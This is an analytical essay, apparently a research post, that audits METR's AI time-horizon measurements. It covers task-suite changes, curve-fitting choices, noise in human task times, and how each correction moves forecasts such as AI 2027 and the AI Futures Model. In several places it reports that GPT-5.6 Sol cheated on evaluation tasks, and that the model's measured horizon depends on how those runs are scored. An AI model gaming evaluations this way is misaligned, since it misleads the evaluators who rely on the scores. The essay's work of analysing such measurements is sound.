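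Publishing both versions lets readers see such effects. METR's results page has the 1.0 series, for models released from 2019 to November 2025, next to the 1.1 series. Neither series includes all the best models. As of August 2026, METR had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it warns that it has limited capacity and may skip releases. A model's absence from the newer series may therefore be unrelated to its ability.

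Old forecasts also have to be judged on a particular suite. Two weeks before METR replaced the original suite, Cotra forecast a time horizon for the end of 2026 with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. If GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week on TH2, it is near her 80th percentile. But the 1.1 suite can't reliably measure horizons that long, and the 1.0 suite certainly can't, so nobody can use them to check how much of the difference from her median is due to the new tasks. Forecasters should name the suite they are using and say how to judge the forecast if the evaluator replaces it.

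### Too few long tasks

The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that included the time horizons of the best 2025 models. The 1.1 suite has more tasks overall, but only five are 16 hours or longer, and none is over 30. A 40-hour horizon estimated from that suite would be longer than any task in it, so the estimate would depend entirely on the shape of the fitted curve.

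With five tasks in that range, solving one more raises a model's success rate there by 20 percentage points, which corresponds to more than a doubling of the horizon on METR's average slope. The fitted curve also uses the shorter tasks, which makes the result more stable, but those tasks become less informative once a model passes nearly all of them.

Running the same tasks more often adds little precision, because a model tends to pass a given task every time or not at all. If it always did, evaluators would need about 44 tasks of similar length to measure a 50% success rate with a standard error of 7.5 percentage points, which is equivalent to half a doubling of task length. METR has about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours.

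In its note on modelling choices, METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the statistical method. The uncertainty from task selection is often a factor of two in either direction, which the published confidence intervals include. Tasks of the same length also differ in subject and messiness, so a horizon can depend on which kind is common at that length.

Much of this error cancels between models of similar ability, but less of it cancels between models released years apart. GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks that take minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6's on tasks that take hours. If the suite's long tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, Opus 4.6's horizon is overestimated and GPT-4's is not, which makes the measured trend too steep.

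Evaluators could spread tasks more evenly over the logarithmic scale of task length and report how many lie within a factor of two of each horizon. They can also estimate in advance the longest horizons a suite can measure. METR built its composite agent as a rough guide to this limit. On the original suite, the composite's horizon was about 10 hours when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was 2 hours 42 minutes. That left fewer than two doublings, or about eight months at one doubling every four months, and even this estimate was optimistic because the composite's results were biased upward.

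### Public and private tasks

METR also removed some tasks that weren't broken, to check whether public tasks had inflated its results. Of the 228 tasks in the 1.1 suite, 34 have public instructions and solutions, although METR asks developers not to train on them. METR recalculated each model's horizon using only the other 194.

Most horizons at 50% reliability changed by no more than 5 to 10%, some up and some down. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Horizons at 80% reliability generally changed more, and for most recent models they fell.

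Contamination would produce a large drop on private tasks. METR traced this drop almost entirely to RE-Bench, its set of long AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. RE-Bench tasks mostly involve optimization, such as improving a program's speed or a model's performance, and Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at such work in other tests too. METR judged the high scores legitimate and suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

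Contamination is a plausible explanation, but removing the public tasks can't confirm it, because all five RE-Bench tasks in the suite are public and would be removed too. The private-only horizon would fall if Opus 4.6 had seen the answers, or if it were simply better at optimization than at other long tasks. Testing it on new, private optimization tasks would distinguish these explanations. If it did equally well on those, contamination would be an unlikely explanation.

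The choice of tasks greatly affects short-term trends. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours on all the tasks implies a doubling time of two months. Its horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks implies a doubling time of nearly five months, if Opus 4.5's horizon on those tasks was also about five hours.

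## Rechecking the fitted curve and the human task times

A time horizon can be wrong even if every task is sound and METR scores every run correctly, because it also depends on the shape of the curve METR fits to the results and on how long METR believes each task takes a person. Both matter most for the newest models, since the suite has few tasks near or above their horizons.

### The success curve

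METR calculates the probability $p$ that a model succeeds on a task as

$$p = \sigma(\beta(\log h - \log t)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length in human time, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the logarithms cancel and the probability of success is $\sigma(0)$, or 50%. A larger $\beta$ makes success fall faster as tasks get longer. The logarithms are natural, so METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.87.

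For each model separately, METR finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely. That means maximizing the weighted log-likelihood

$$\sum_i w_i \left[ s_i \log p_i + (1 - s_i)\log(1 - p_i) \right]$$

where $s_i$ is the share of the model's runs on task $i$ that succeeded, and $w_i$ is the task's family weight, one over the square root of the family's size. The weighting turns out not to matter much. In its March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR found that dropping it changes horizons by less than 10%.

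The same two numbers give the horizon at any other level of reliability. For 80% it is

$$h_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

which is about a fifth of the 50% horizon on the average slope. The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement. As METR's January note points out, a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because its new successes flatten the curve.

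### Failures on very short tasks

The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon and the average slope should fail a one-minute task about once in 300 attempts. Real models fail more often than that, and the fit gives those failures a lot of weight. A failure that the curve gave a 0.1% chance lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as one it gave a 50% chance. The best-fitting curve is therefore flatter, which makes such failures less improbable.

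This happened to Claude Opus 4.6. Its 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so doubling a task's length multiplied its odds of failure by about 1.5, compared with 1.8 for a curve with the average slope. Its curve predicts one failure in about 50 attempts at a one-minute task.

Flattening the curve also moves the point where it crosses 50%. Most of the suite's tasks are much shorter than 12 hours, and the curve still has to match Opus 4.6's results on them. A flatter curve falls more slowly from there, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has few long tasks to constrain it. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, so flattening the curve moves the crossing point toward shorter tasks.

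To see how much this mattered, METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The edited results were strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially.

A false failure on a one-minute task can lengthen a strong model's horizon, so correcting the model's scores upward can shorten it. The shortest tasks therefore deserve a careful check for faults, even though the model nearly always solves them.

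### The mistake corrected in March 2026

Until March 3, 2026, METR's software fitted each curve by maximizing 10 times the log-likelihood minus a penalty of $\beta^2$. The penalty favored a smaller $\beta$, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. METR fixed this by raising the multiplier from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

The correction shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of early models less. It generally lengthened 80% horizons, most for the early models. According to Wikipedia's *METR* article, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes, and its 80% horizon rose from 1 hour 3 minutes to 1 hour 10 minutes.

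The first and last models give a rough estimate of the effect on the doubling time. GPT-4 came out 35 months before Opus 4.6 and had a horizon of about four minutes. With the mistake, the horizon had doubled 7.8 times since then, or once every 137 days. Correcting it reduces that to 7.5 doublings, or one every 142 days, so the doubling time rises by about 4%. If the correction also lengthened GPT-4's horizon by 10%, as it may have done for a weak model, the doubling time becomes 145 days.

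The correction changes the trend more over a shorter period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year before Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about an hour. Between those two models, the correction lengthens the doubling time from 95 days to 102, or by 8%.

End-point estimates like these depend heavily on the two models chosen. If GPT-4's horizon had been eight minutes instead of four, the corrected doubling time would be 164 days. Such estimates are better for comparing treatments of the same data than for establishing the rate.

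### Other curves

After finding one mistake, METR refitted the data in about a dozen ways to see whether other reasonable choices would also have changed the results. Some kept the logistic formula but used the same slope for every model, or capped the predicted success rate at 99.5% to allow for careless errors. (Research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts.) Others used curves that approach certainty more slowly, or minimized squared errors so that a single surprising failure would count for less. The simplest used no formula and averaged the success rate over tasks within a factor of two in length.

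For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive. METR then tested each method by leaving out one family of tasks for one model, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting the missing results. It repeated this for every family and model. The method that used the same slope for every model predicted best. METR's figures imply that this method gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% less than the published one.

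Nguyen and Fithian reached the same conclusion in their October 2026 reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models. The common slope predicted more accurately than METR's original method on 11 of their 12 measures, so they used it as their baseline and tried to improve on it.

Their main change was to drop the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Instead, they fitted one flexible curve from human time to difficulty for all the models. The curve could bend but never turn downward. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. The new method did better than the baseline on all 12 measures.

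The improvement came mostly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly the same, so this reanalysis gives no reason to shorten the latest horizon more than the common slope already does.

Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also leaves the trend largely intact. Release dates are not used to fit the curves, and Nguyen and Fithian say that they do not challenge the exponential growth. Their method also gives each model an ability score without using human task times. When they rescaled these scores to compare them with METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical. METR's chart may therefore track ability on the suite quite well even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

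That is reassuring about past growth but less so about forecasts in hours or months. The relationship between human time and difficulty is roughly linear over most of the current range, but it may not stay so for longer tasks. Horizons could jump without much improvement in ability if week-long tasks are barely harder for models than day-long ones, or stall while ability keeps growing if they are much harder.

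### Noise in the human times

When nobody has successfully completed a task under timed conditions, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. About 29% of the lengths Nguyen and Fithian used are such estimates, but the share is much higher among long tasks. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

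METR measured the noise in the task lengths by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing estimates with measured times on tasks that had both. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's presumed true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. If the errors are independent, averaging four attempts should bring the result within a factor of about 1.6 in 80% of cases.

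Noise in the human task times biases the horizon estimates. It exaggerates the length of the longest tasks, which lengthens the newest models' 50% horizons. It also shortens 80% horizons, because when a hard task's listed length is too short, a model's failure on it looks like a failure on an easy task.

METR tried two corrections. The first treated every task listed at more than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This shortened recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15% and affected older models less. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so gross overestimates of how long the longest tasks take can't be the only reason those horizons are long.

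For the second correction, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), METR added more random errors to the task lengths, refitted the horizons, and repeated this 200 times at each of several noise levels. It then extended the relationship between noise and horizon backward to estimate the horizons without noise. Adding about as much noise as the data already contained lengthened Opus 4.6's horizon by more than half on average. Extrapolating to zero noise shortened it by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

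This estimate is very uncertain. In some of the simulations, the extra noise had no effect, and in others it more than doubled the horizon. METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Its central estimates for Opus 4.6 with the original type of curve were reductions of 25–40%, depending on details such as whether public tasks were included.

The corrections for the curve and for noise overlap, so a forecaster should not apply one after the other. Using a common slope shortens Opus 4.6's horizon by 30%, and removing noise shortens it by 36%. If the two were independent, applying both would leave about 5 hours 20 minutes, but METR got 7 hours 51 minutes when it combined them. Across the four types of curve for which METR could calculate it, the noise-adjusted horizon was between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

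The table shows what each treatment would do to the doubling time if it left GPT-4's and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons unchanged:

| Treatment | Opus 4.6's horizon | Doubling time since GPT-4 | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty mistake | 14 h 30 min | 137 days | 95 days |
| Mistake corrected | 11 h 59 min | 142 days | 102 days |
| No failures under 15 minutes | 9 h | 151 days | 115 days |
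| Common slope | 8 h 20 min | 153 days | 119 days |
| Noise removed | 7 h 38 min | 156 days | 125 days |

Leaving the older models unchanged is realistic for noise, because METR found no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, but it is only an approximation for the common slope.

All these horizons fall within Opus 4.6's 95% interval, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. The corrections still matter, because most of the alternatives METR tried shorten the newest horizons. About eight hours seems a better central estimate than 12, given how well the common slope predicted results. This choice lengthens the doubling time since GPT-4 by roughly a tenth and the doubling time over the latest year by roughly a fifth, so it affects claims of a recent acceleration more than it affects the longer trend.

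### Uncertainty in the human times

METR computes its confidence intervals by resampling task families, tasks and runs, and treats each task's length as exact. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis added the uncertainty in those lengths, allowing for the small number of attempts at each task, failed attempts, and tasks whose lengths were guesses.

The intervals around the models' horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

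Including people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. Suppose three people finish a task in about four hours and a fourth gives up after eight. METR uses only the three successes. A method that also uses the failure treats it as evidence that the task would have taken the fourth person more than eight hours, so the estimated task length rises. METR says it leaves failures out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. It also notes that using the arithmetic mean of the successful times, instead of the geometric mean, would raise the average times by about 25%.

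These choices barely change the slope because they affect all the models similarly. Even if including failures had raised GPT-4's horizon by 28% and Opus 4.6's by 47%, the difference would have added only 0.2 doublings to the 7.5 between them and shortened the doubling time by less than 3%.

Redefining the horizon to account for human failures can change the slope a great deal. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares each model with the people METR timed, who also succeed less often on longer tasks. Its horizon is the longest task length at which the model is more reliable than those people. On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

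The formula shows why the difference is so large. If the model's curve has slope $\beta_m$ and the human curve has the flatter slope $\beta_h$, each doubling of the model's 50% horizon moves the crossing point by

$$\frac{\beta_m}{\beta_m - \beta_h}$$

doublings. A human slope 72% as steep as the model's is enough to turn 6.8 months into 1.9. At 60% the result would be 2.7 months, and at 80% it would be 1.4. The rate therefore depends on exactly how human success falls with task length, which is hard to measure if people often fail for irrelevant reasons. It also answers a different question from METR's trend, so a forecaster can't substitute it for the 50% doubling time.

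### Are the people METR timed representative?

Neither reanalysis can detect an error that all the human times share. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the times share several such errors, and that these errors make the chart useless. For HCAST, METR's general task suite, 140 people made 563 attempts. The original time-horizon paper used 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. METR recruited the participants mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and some worked on tasks outside their specialty.

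Witkin also objects to how participants were paid. They earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so working slowly could earn them more. There was a bonus for success and another for the fastest person on each task, who received the hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time. If four equally fast people each took about an hour, the speed bonus would earn each of them 15 minutes' pay on average, the same as working 15 minutes longer. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, however, METR describes the pay structure as pushing the times toward a lower bound. It is hard to tell which way the pay biased the times without trying another pay scheme.

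There is better evidence that people who know the work would be faster, as the maintainers of METR's own code were. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project. But the time horizon is meant to reflect a newcomer's speed, so METR's times aren't wrong just because maintainers work faster. A forecast of when agents will replace experienced staff should use shorter times.

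Witkin is right that METR's published intervals omit the uncertainty in human times. He expected that uncertainty to be enormous, but ErnestScribbler's figure of 14% suggests that random variation between people is a minor problem. A biased sample could still be a major problem, because calculations from the same people's times can't show how long others would have taken.

### Which of these errors would cancel

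Slow contractors would not affect the doubling time if they made every task look too long by the same factor. Witkin replies that the error probably varies with task length. He argues that experts couldn't finish very short tasks much faster than the contractors did, but might finish long ones far sooner. In that case, the true doubling time would be longer than METR's estimate.

Only the ratio between the errors at the two ends of the trend matters. Let human times be $k_1$ times too long near the first model's horizon and $k_2$ times too long near the last one's. If the measured horizon doubled $N$ times over a period $T$, then

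$$D_{\text{true}} = \frac{T}{N - \log_2(k_2/k_1)}$$

Some invented errors show the possible effects on the 7.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6:

| Error in human times | $k_1$, near 4 minutes | $k_2$, near 12 hours | Opus 4.6's true horizon | True doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks equally overestimated | 5 | 5 | 2.4 hours | 142 days |
| Only long tasks overestimated | 1 | 5 | 2.4 hours | 206 days |
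| Long tasks overestimated more | 2 | 5 | 2.4 hours | 173 days |
| Stronger people timed on long tasks | 1 | 0.5 | 24 hours | 125 days |

The second row is close to Witkin's argument and would lengthen the doubling time by 45%. But his own evidence makes it unlikely that the times for short tasks are free of error. If half the time people spend on a short task goes to instructions that an experienced colleague would not need, those times are twice as long as they should be, and the third row applies. METR's doubling time of 142 days is then 18% too short. As the overhead rises from 25% to 75%, $k_1$ would rise from 1.3 to 4, and the true doubling time would fall from 191 to 149 days.

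The last row lists the bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had timed them. Horizons would then have grown faster than METR's trend. However, METR says that contractors who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. If the machine learning tasks tend to be longer, as the research tasks in RE-Bench are, less experienced people may have timed more of the long tasks, which would create the opposite bias.

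The finding that doubling times change by less than 10% therefore covers only the errors that ErnestScribbler could vary. It does not rule out the errors in the second or third row. If the error in the second row grew steadily with task length, it would lengthen the doubling time by roughly a fifth over the longer record since GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds.

METR could settle part of this with data it already has. HCAST participants attempted about four tasks each, so an analyst who knew which attempts came from the same person could estimate each person's speed and each task's length together. That would show whether faster people did the longer tasks, if enough people attempted both short and long ones. Testing Witkin's argument requires new timings, in which specialists with relevant experience attempt a random sample of short and long tasks. If they are three times as fast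 on both, the doubling time would not change. The 26 tasks of eight hours or more that have no measured times are the most useful place to start, though timing each one once would take at least 208 hours of work.

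## Moving the forecast dates

A corrected time horizon and a corrected doubling time give a new forecast date. In this example, the milestone is a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, and the starting point is GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026. METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the model's cheating. The example uses the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports for METR's newest task suite.

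Growing from 11.3 hours to 167 hours takes $\log_2(167/11.3) \approx 3.9$ doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is 14 months, so the trend reaches the milestone in August 2027. The table shows the same calculation for the other horizons and for the original paper's doubling time of seven months.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
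| 11.3 hours (cheating as failure) | 3.9 | 14 months | 27 months |
| 71 hours (cheating runs discarded) | 1.2 | 4 months | 9 months |
| Over 270 hours (cheating as success) | none | already passed | already passed |

At the faster rate, starting from 71 hours instead of 11.3, a sixfold difference in level, brings the date forward by nearly 10 months. Using the wrong doubling time shifts the date by 13 months, and the level would have to be wrong by a factor of about 13 to shift it as much. For a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the wrong doubling time shifts the date by 25 months, while the difference in level still shifts it by 10.

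METR's November results give some reason to prefer the lowest starting point. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the three starting points would have grown by November 20 to about 29 hours, 180 hours and at least 680 hours. Faisal reports that the best models can finish tasks of about a working week, or 40 hours. The new suite may not be comparable with the old one, but the 180-hour projection would match that result only if the new suite gave horizons 4.5 times shorter.

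Starting a forecast from a single model is risky even when its score is right. With cheating counted as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol was no better than Claude Opus 4.6, which had reached 12 hours four months earlier. Starting from Opus 4.6 gives a date of March 2027, five months sooner than starting from Sol. The height of the fitted line is a better starting point because it depends less on which model came out last.

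### Corrections that change both

Correcting the newest model's horizon usually changes the rate as well. The previous section gave several versions of Opus 4.6's horizon, each with the doubling time it implies since GPT-4. Extending each trend from Opus 4.6's release in February 2026 gives these dates:

| Treatment | Opus 4.6's horizon | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| With METR's penalty mistake | 14 h 30 min | 137 days | June 2027 |
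| Mistake corrected | 11 h 59 min | 142 days | July 2027 |
| Common slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 153 days | November 2027 |
| Noise in human times removed | 7 h 38 min | 156 days | December 2027 |
| Long tasks' human times five times too long | 2.4 h | 206 days | July 2029 |

METR has adopted only the first correction, which delays the milestone by about two months. Removing the noise would delay it by another five months, three from the shorter horizon and two from the slower rate. The last row shows a hypothetical error of the kind Witkin suspects, which would delay the milestone by two years, much more than any correction that METR's existing data support.

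### Carrying the uncertainty through

A single date hides how uncertain the inputs are. The usual way to show this is to resample the data:

1. Draw task families at random from the suite, with replacement, then tasks within each family and runs within each task. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Refit every model's curve to the tasks drawn.
3. Choose the record-holders again and fit a new trend line.
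4. Extend the line to the milestone and note the date.
5. Repeat this thousands of times, and report the median date and the range that contains, say, the middle 80%.

All the models must use the same draw of tasks. Drawing tasks separately for each model would treat their shared errors as independent and make the slope look less certain than it is.

The horizon and the rate also have to come from the same sample. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and Opus 4.6, released a year later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If the second figure were wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the rate given by a trend through these two models alone would change too.

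| Opus 4.6's true horizon | Months to milestone, rate held fixed | Months to milestone, rate refitted |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 16 | 22 |
| 12 hours | 13 | 13 |
| 24 hours | 9 | 7 |

A forecaster who varies only the horizon gets a range of seven months, less than half the true range of 15. The refitted range also extends further toward later dates than earlier ones. In a few samples from a short trend, the slope may even be flat, so the trend never reaches the milestone. One such sample makes the average date meaningless, so forecasters should report medians and percentiles.

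Resampling treats each score and each human time as correct. The procedure can also vary the human times using ErnestScribbler's method, but disputed runs need a separate calculation for each way of treating them. If cheating runs count as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol's 95% interval is 5 to 40 hours, which puts the milestone 7 to 18 months away at the 3.6-month rate. If cheating runs are discarded, the interval is 13 to 11,400 hours, which puts the milestone anywhere from 13 months away to already passed. Pooling these samples would produce one wide range and hide the reason for its width.

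### METR's November 2025 projection

METR published a forecast of this kind in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the date it covered has now passed. To assess whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months, for example by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, METR calculated an upper bound. It assumed that no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power would break the trend.

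METR resampled its data to jointly estimate how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing and the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In each sample, it extended the trend from that horizon at that rate. It started the projection 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model internally. METR then took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons for each future date, which gave 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR thought that most reasonable variants of the calculation would give less than 20 hours.

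METR added GPT-5.4 to its results page on April 10. The model's horizon was about 5.7 hours with cheating counted as failure, according to Smith, less than half the bound. It was about 13 hours with cheating counted as success, just under the bound.

The first figure is the fair comparison, because METR had counted cheating as failure when it made the projection. METR had also estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon under the most generous treatment, counting cheating as success and removing the seven faulty tasks. The result was about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice the main estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR still considered that horizon far from concerning, but if the projection's bound grew in proportion, it would have been about 26 hours, past the 20-hour mark.

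GPT-5.4's result is weak evidence that the trend was right. If the method is well calibrated, results should fall below a 97.5th percentile 39 times out of 40, and more often if growth is slower than the method assumes. The central trend is a better test. Five months of growth from 2 hours 42 minutes gives 4.4 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 6.4 hours with a four-month one. GPT-5.4's 5.7 hours falls between them, and horizon estimates are too imprecise to show which doubling time was closer.

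The 60-day allowance also makes GPT-5.4 an incomplete test, because the bound applied to whatever OpenAI had internally in April. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in late June. If OpenAI already had a similar model in April, the projection held only if cheating counts as failure. Counting it that way gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, which is within the bound, while the other estimates of 71 and 270 hours are far above it.

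The projection also did not cover other developers. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, already exceeded the bound for OpenAI's models in April, and fell below it only after the March correction. If METR had applied the same bound to every developer, whether the projection failed would have depended on a small mistake in curve fitting.

### A one-month horizon in 2030

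In METR's January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa, first author on the original time-horizon paper, still defended its long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months and its extrapolation to a one-month horizon in 2030. He considered these more important than the exact horizon of any model.

Audits have barely changed the long-run growth rate, but 2030 now looks late for a one-month time horizon. When Kwa wrote the note, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. If that horizon doubles every six to seven months, it will reach one month in the second half of 2028, or slightly before. The original trend line started lower, and faster growth since 2024 had carried the best models above it.

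With a measured horizon of 11.3 hours in June 2026, the date moves to 2030 only if horizons double no faster than about every 11 months. If the true horizon were only a tenth of the measured one, a doubling time of seven months would give September 2030. For that second case, auditors would have to find both a very large error in the measured horizon and a growth rate about half as fast as the reported one.

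The meaning of a one-month horizon is less clear. Kwa points out that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. METR has no tasks in which an agent repeatedly consults a person, so its data can't show whether a model with a very long horizon could do a project alone or would need a manager's feedback. The trend line may cross 167 hours some time before or after a model can do a month of ordinary work.

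### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, described AI progress from 2025 through 2027, with AI advancing from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. It included measurable predictions so that it could later be compared with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) concluded that quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace.

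The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was one of the clearest misses. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey also overestimated progress, predicting 88% by the end of the year, when the best score was 81%.

Both predictions were above the 83.6% ceiling implied by OpenAI's later audit. If the best agent of mid-2025 passed none of the flawed tasks, it solved 89% of the sound ones, so the scenario's prediction was still too optimistic. But a forecaster who judges the pace of progress by the published score will overestimate how far AI lagged behind the scenario.

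Auditing a forecast can evidently move dates as much as auditing a benchmark. The forecast's grade for time horizons depended on a mistake in the graph the project had published. METR's 80% horizons were growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's model. Progress forecast to take two years takes three years at 0.66 times the predicted pace and 23 months at 1.04 times.

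If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead. By August they had more data and put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. They had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation because they were old, so the miss on SWE-bench no longer lowered that figure.

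### The AI Futures model

The same group maintains a quantitative forecast, the AI Futures Model. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for software improvements) it would take to reach the Automated Coder.

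The model's weak point, according to Kwa's note, is its parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Reasonable values can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. One argument for accelerating growth is that an AI that could do anything a person can would have no finite time horizon. The curve would therefore have to bend upward eventually, but nobody knows when or by how much.

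A simplified version in calendar time shows why this matters. Let the first doubling take $D$ months and each later one take $r$ times as long as the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

$$D \cdot \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

months. Starting from 11.3 hours, with a first doubling of 3.6 months, the milestones are this far away:

| Each doubling takes | One month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
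|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 12 months | 20 months |
| The same time | 14 months | 27 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 16 months | 37 months |

In the first row, the horizon becomes infinite after $D/(1-r)$, or 36 months. The assumption hardly affects the forecast date for a one-month horizon but changes the date for a horizon of one working year by almost a year and a half.

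Evidence for such a bend has to come from the newest models. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Later models are more informative about acceleration, but their horizons are the least reliable, and a growing error can look just like the expected bend.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was METR's switch to its 1.1 suite, which had a faster trend. The switch, new models and a further look at the existing data led Kokotajlo to shorten his doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland to shorten his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder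 would need from three years to one.

A plain exponential shows roughly how far each change moved Kokotajlo's forecast. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. Lowering the requirement to one working year removes 1.6 doublings, or about nine months at the old rate. Nearly 11 doublings remain, and shortening each by 1.5 months removes another 16 months. His median moved by only about a year and a half because the full model does not assume a plain exponential.

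Of the reasons for moving the dates, the new suite was the closest to an audit, because METR removed flawed tasks when it changed suites. The change brought the dates forward. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* drew a similar conclusion from it, treating the faster rate as the most important news and as suggesting a median of three years to artificial general intelligence. But it compared the new rate with the old seven-month figure, so it counted some of the effect of changing the tasks as progress.

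Low horizons have also moved forecasts later. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt judged artificial general intelligence before 2029 substantially less likely than he had before, partly because GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and he had thought very fast progress might already have produced an eight-hour horizon. Correcting for the faulty tasks would have raised GPT-5's horizon only to about three hours, so an audit would not have changed his conclusion. Opus 4.6 passed the eight-hour mark six months later.

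### From time horizons to other evidence

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project no longer relied mainly on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave two reasons: nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed too much about how growth would accelerate. The project gave more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and added a third method based on revenue.

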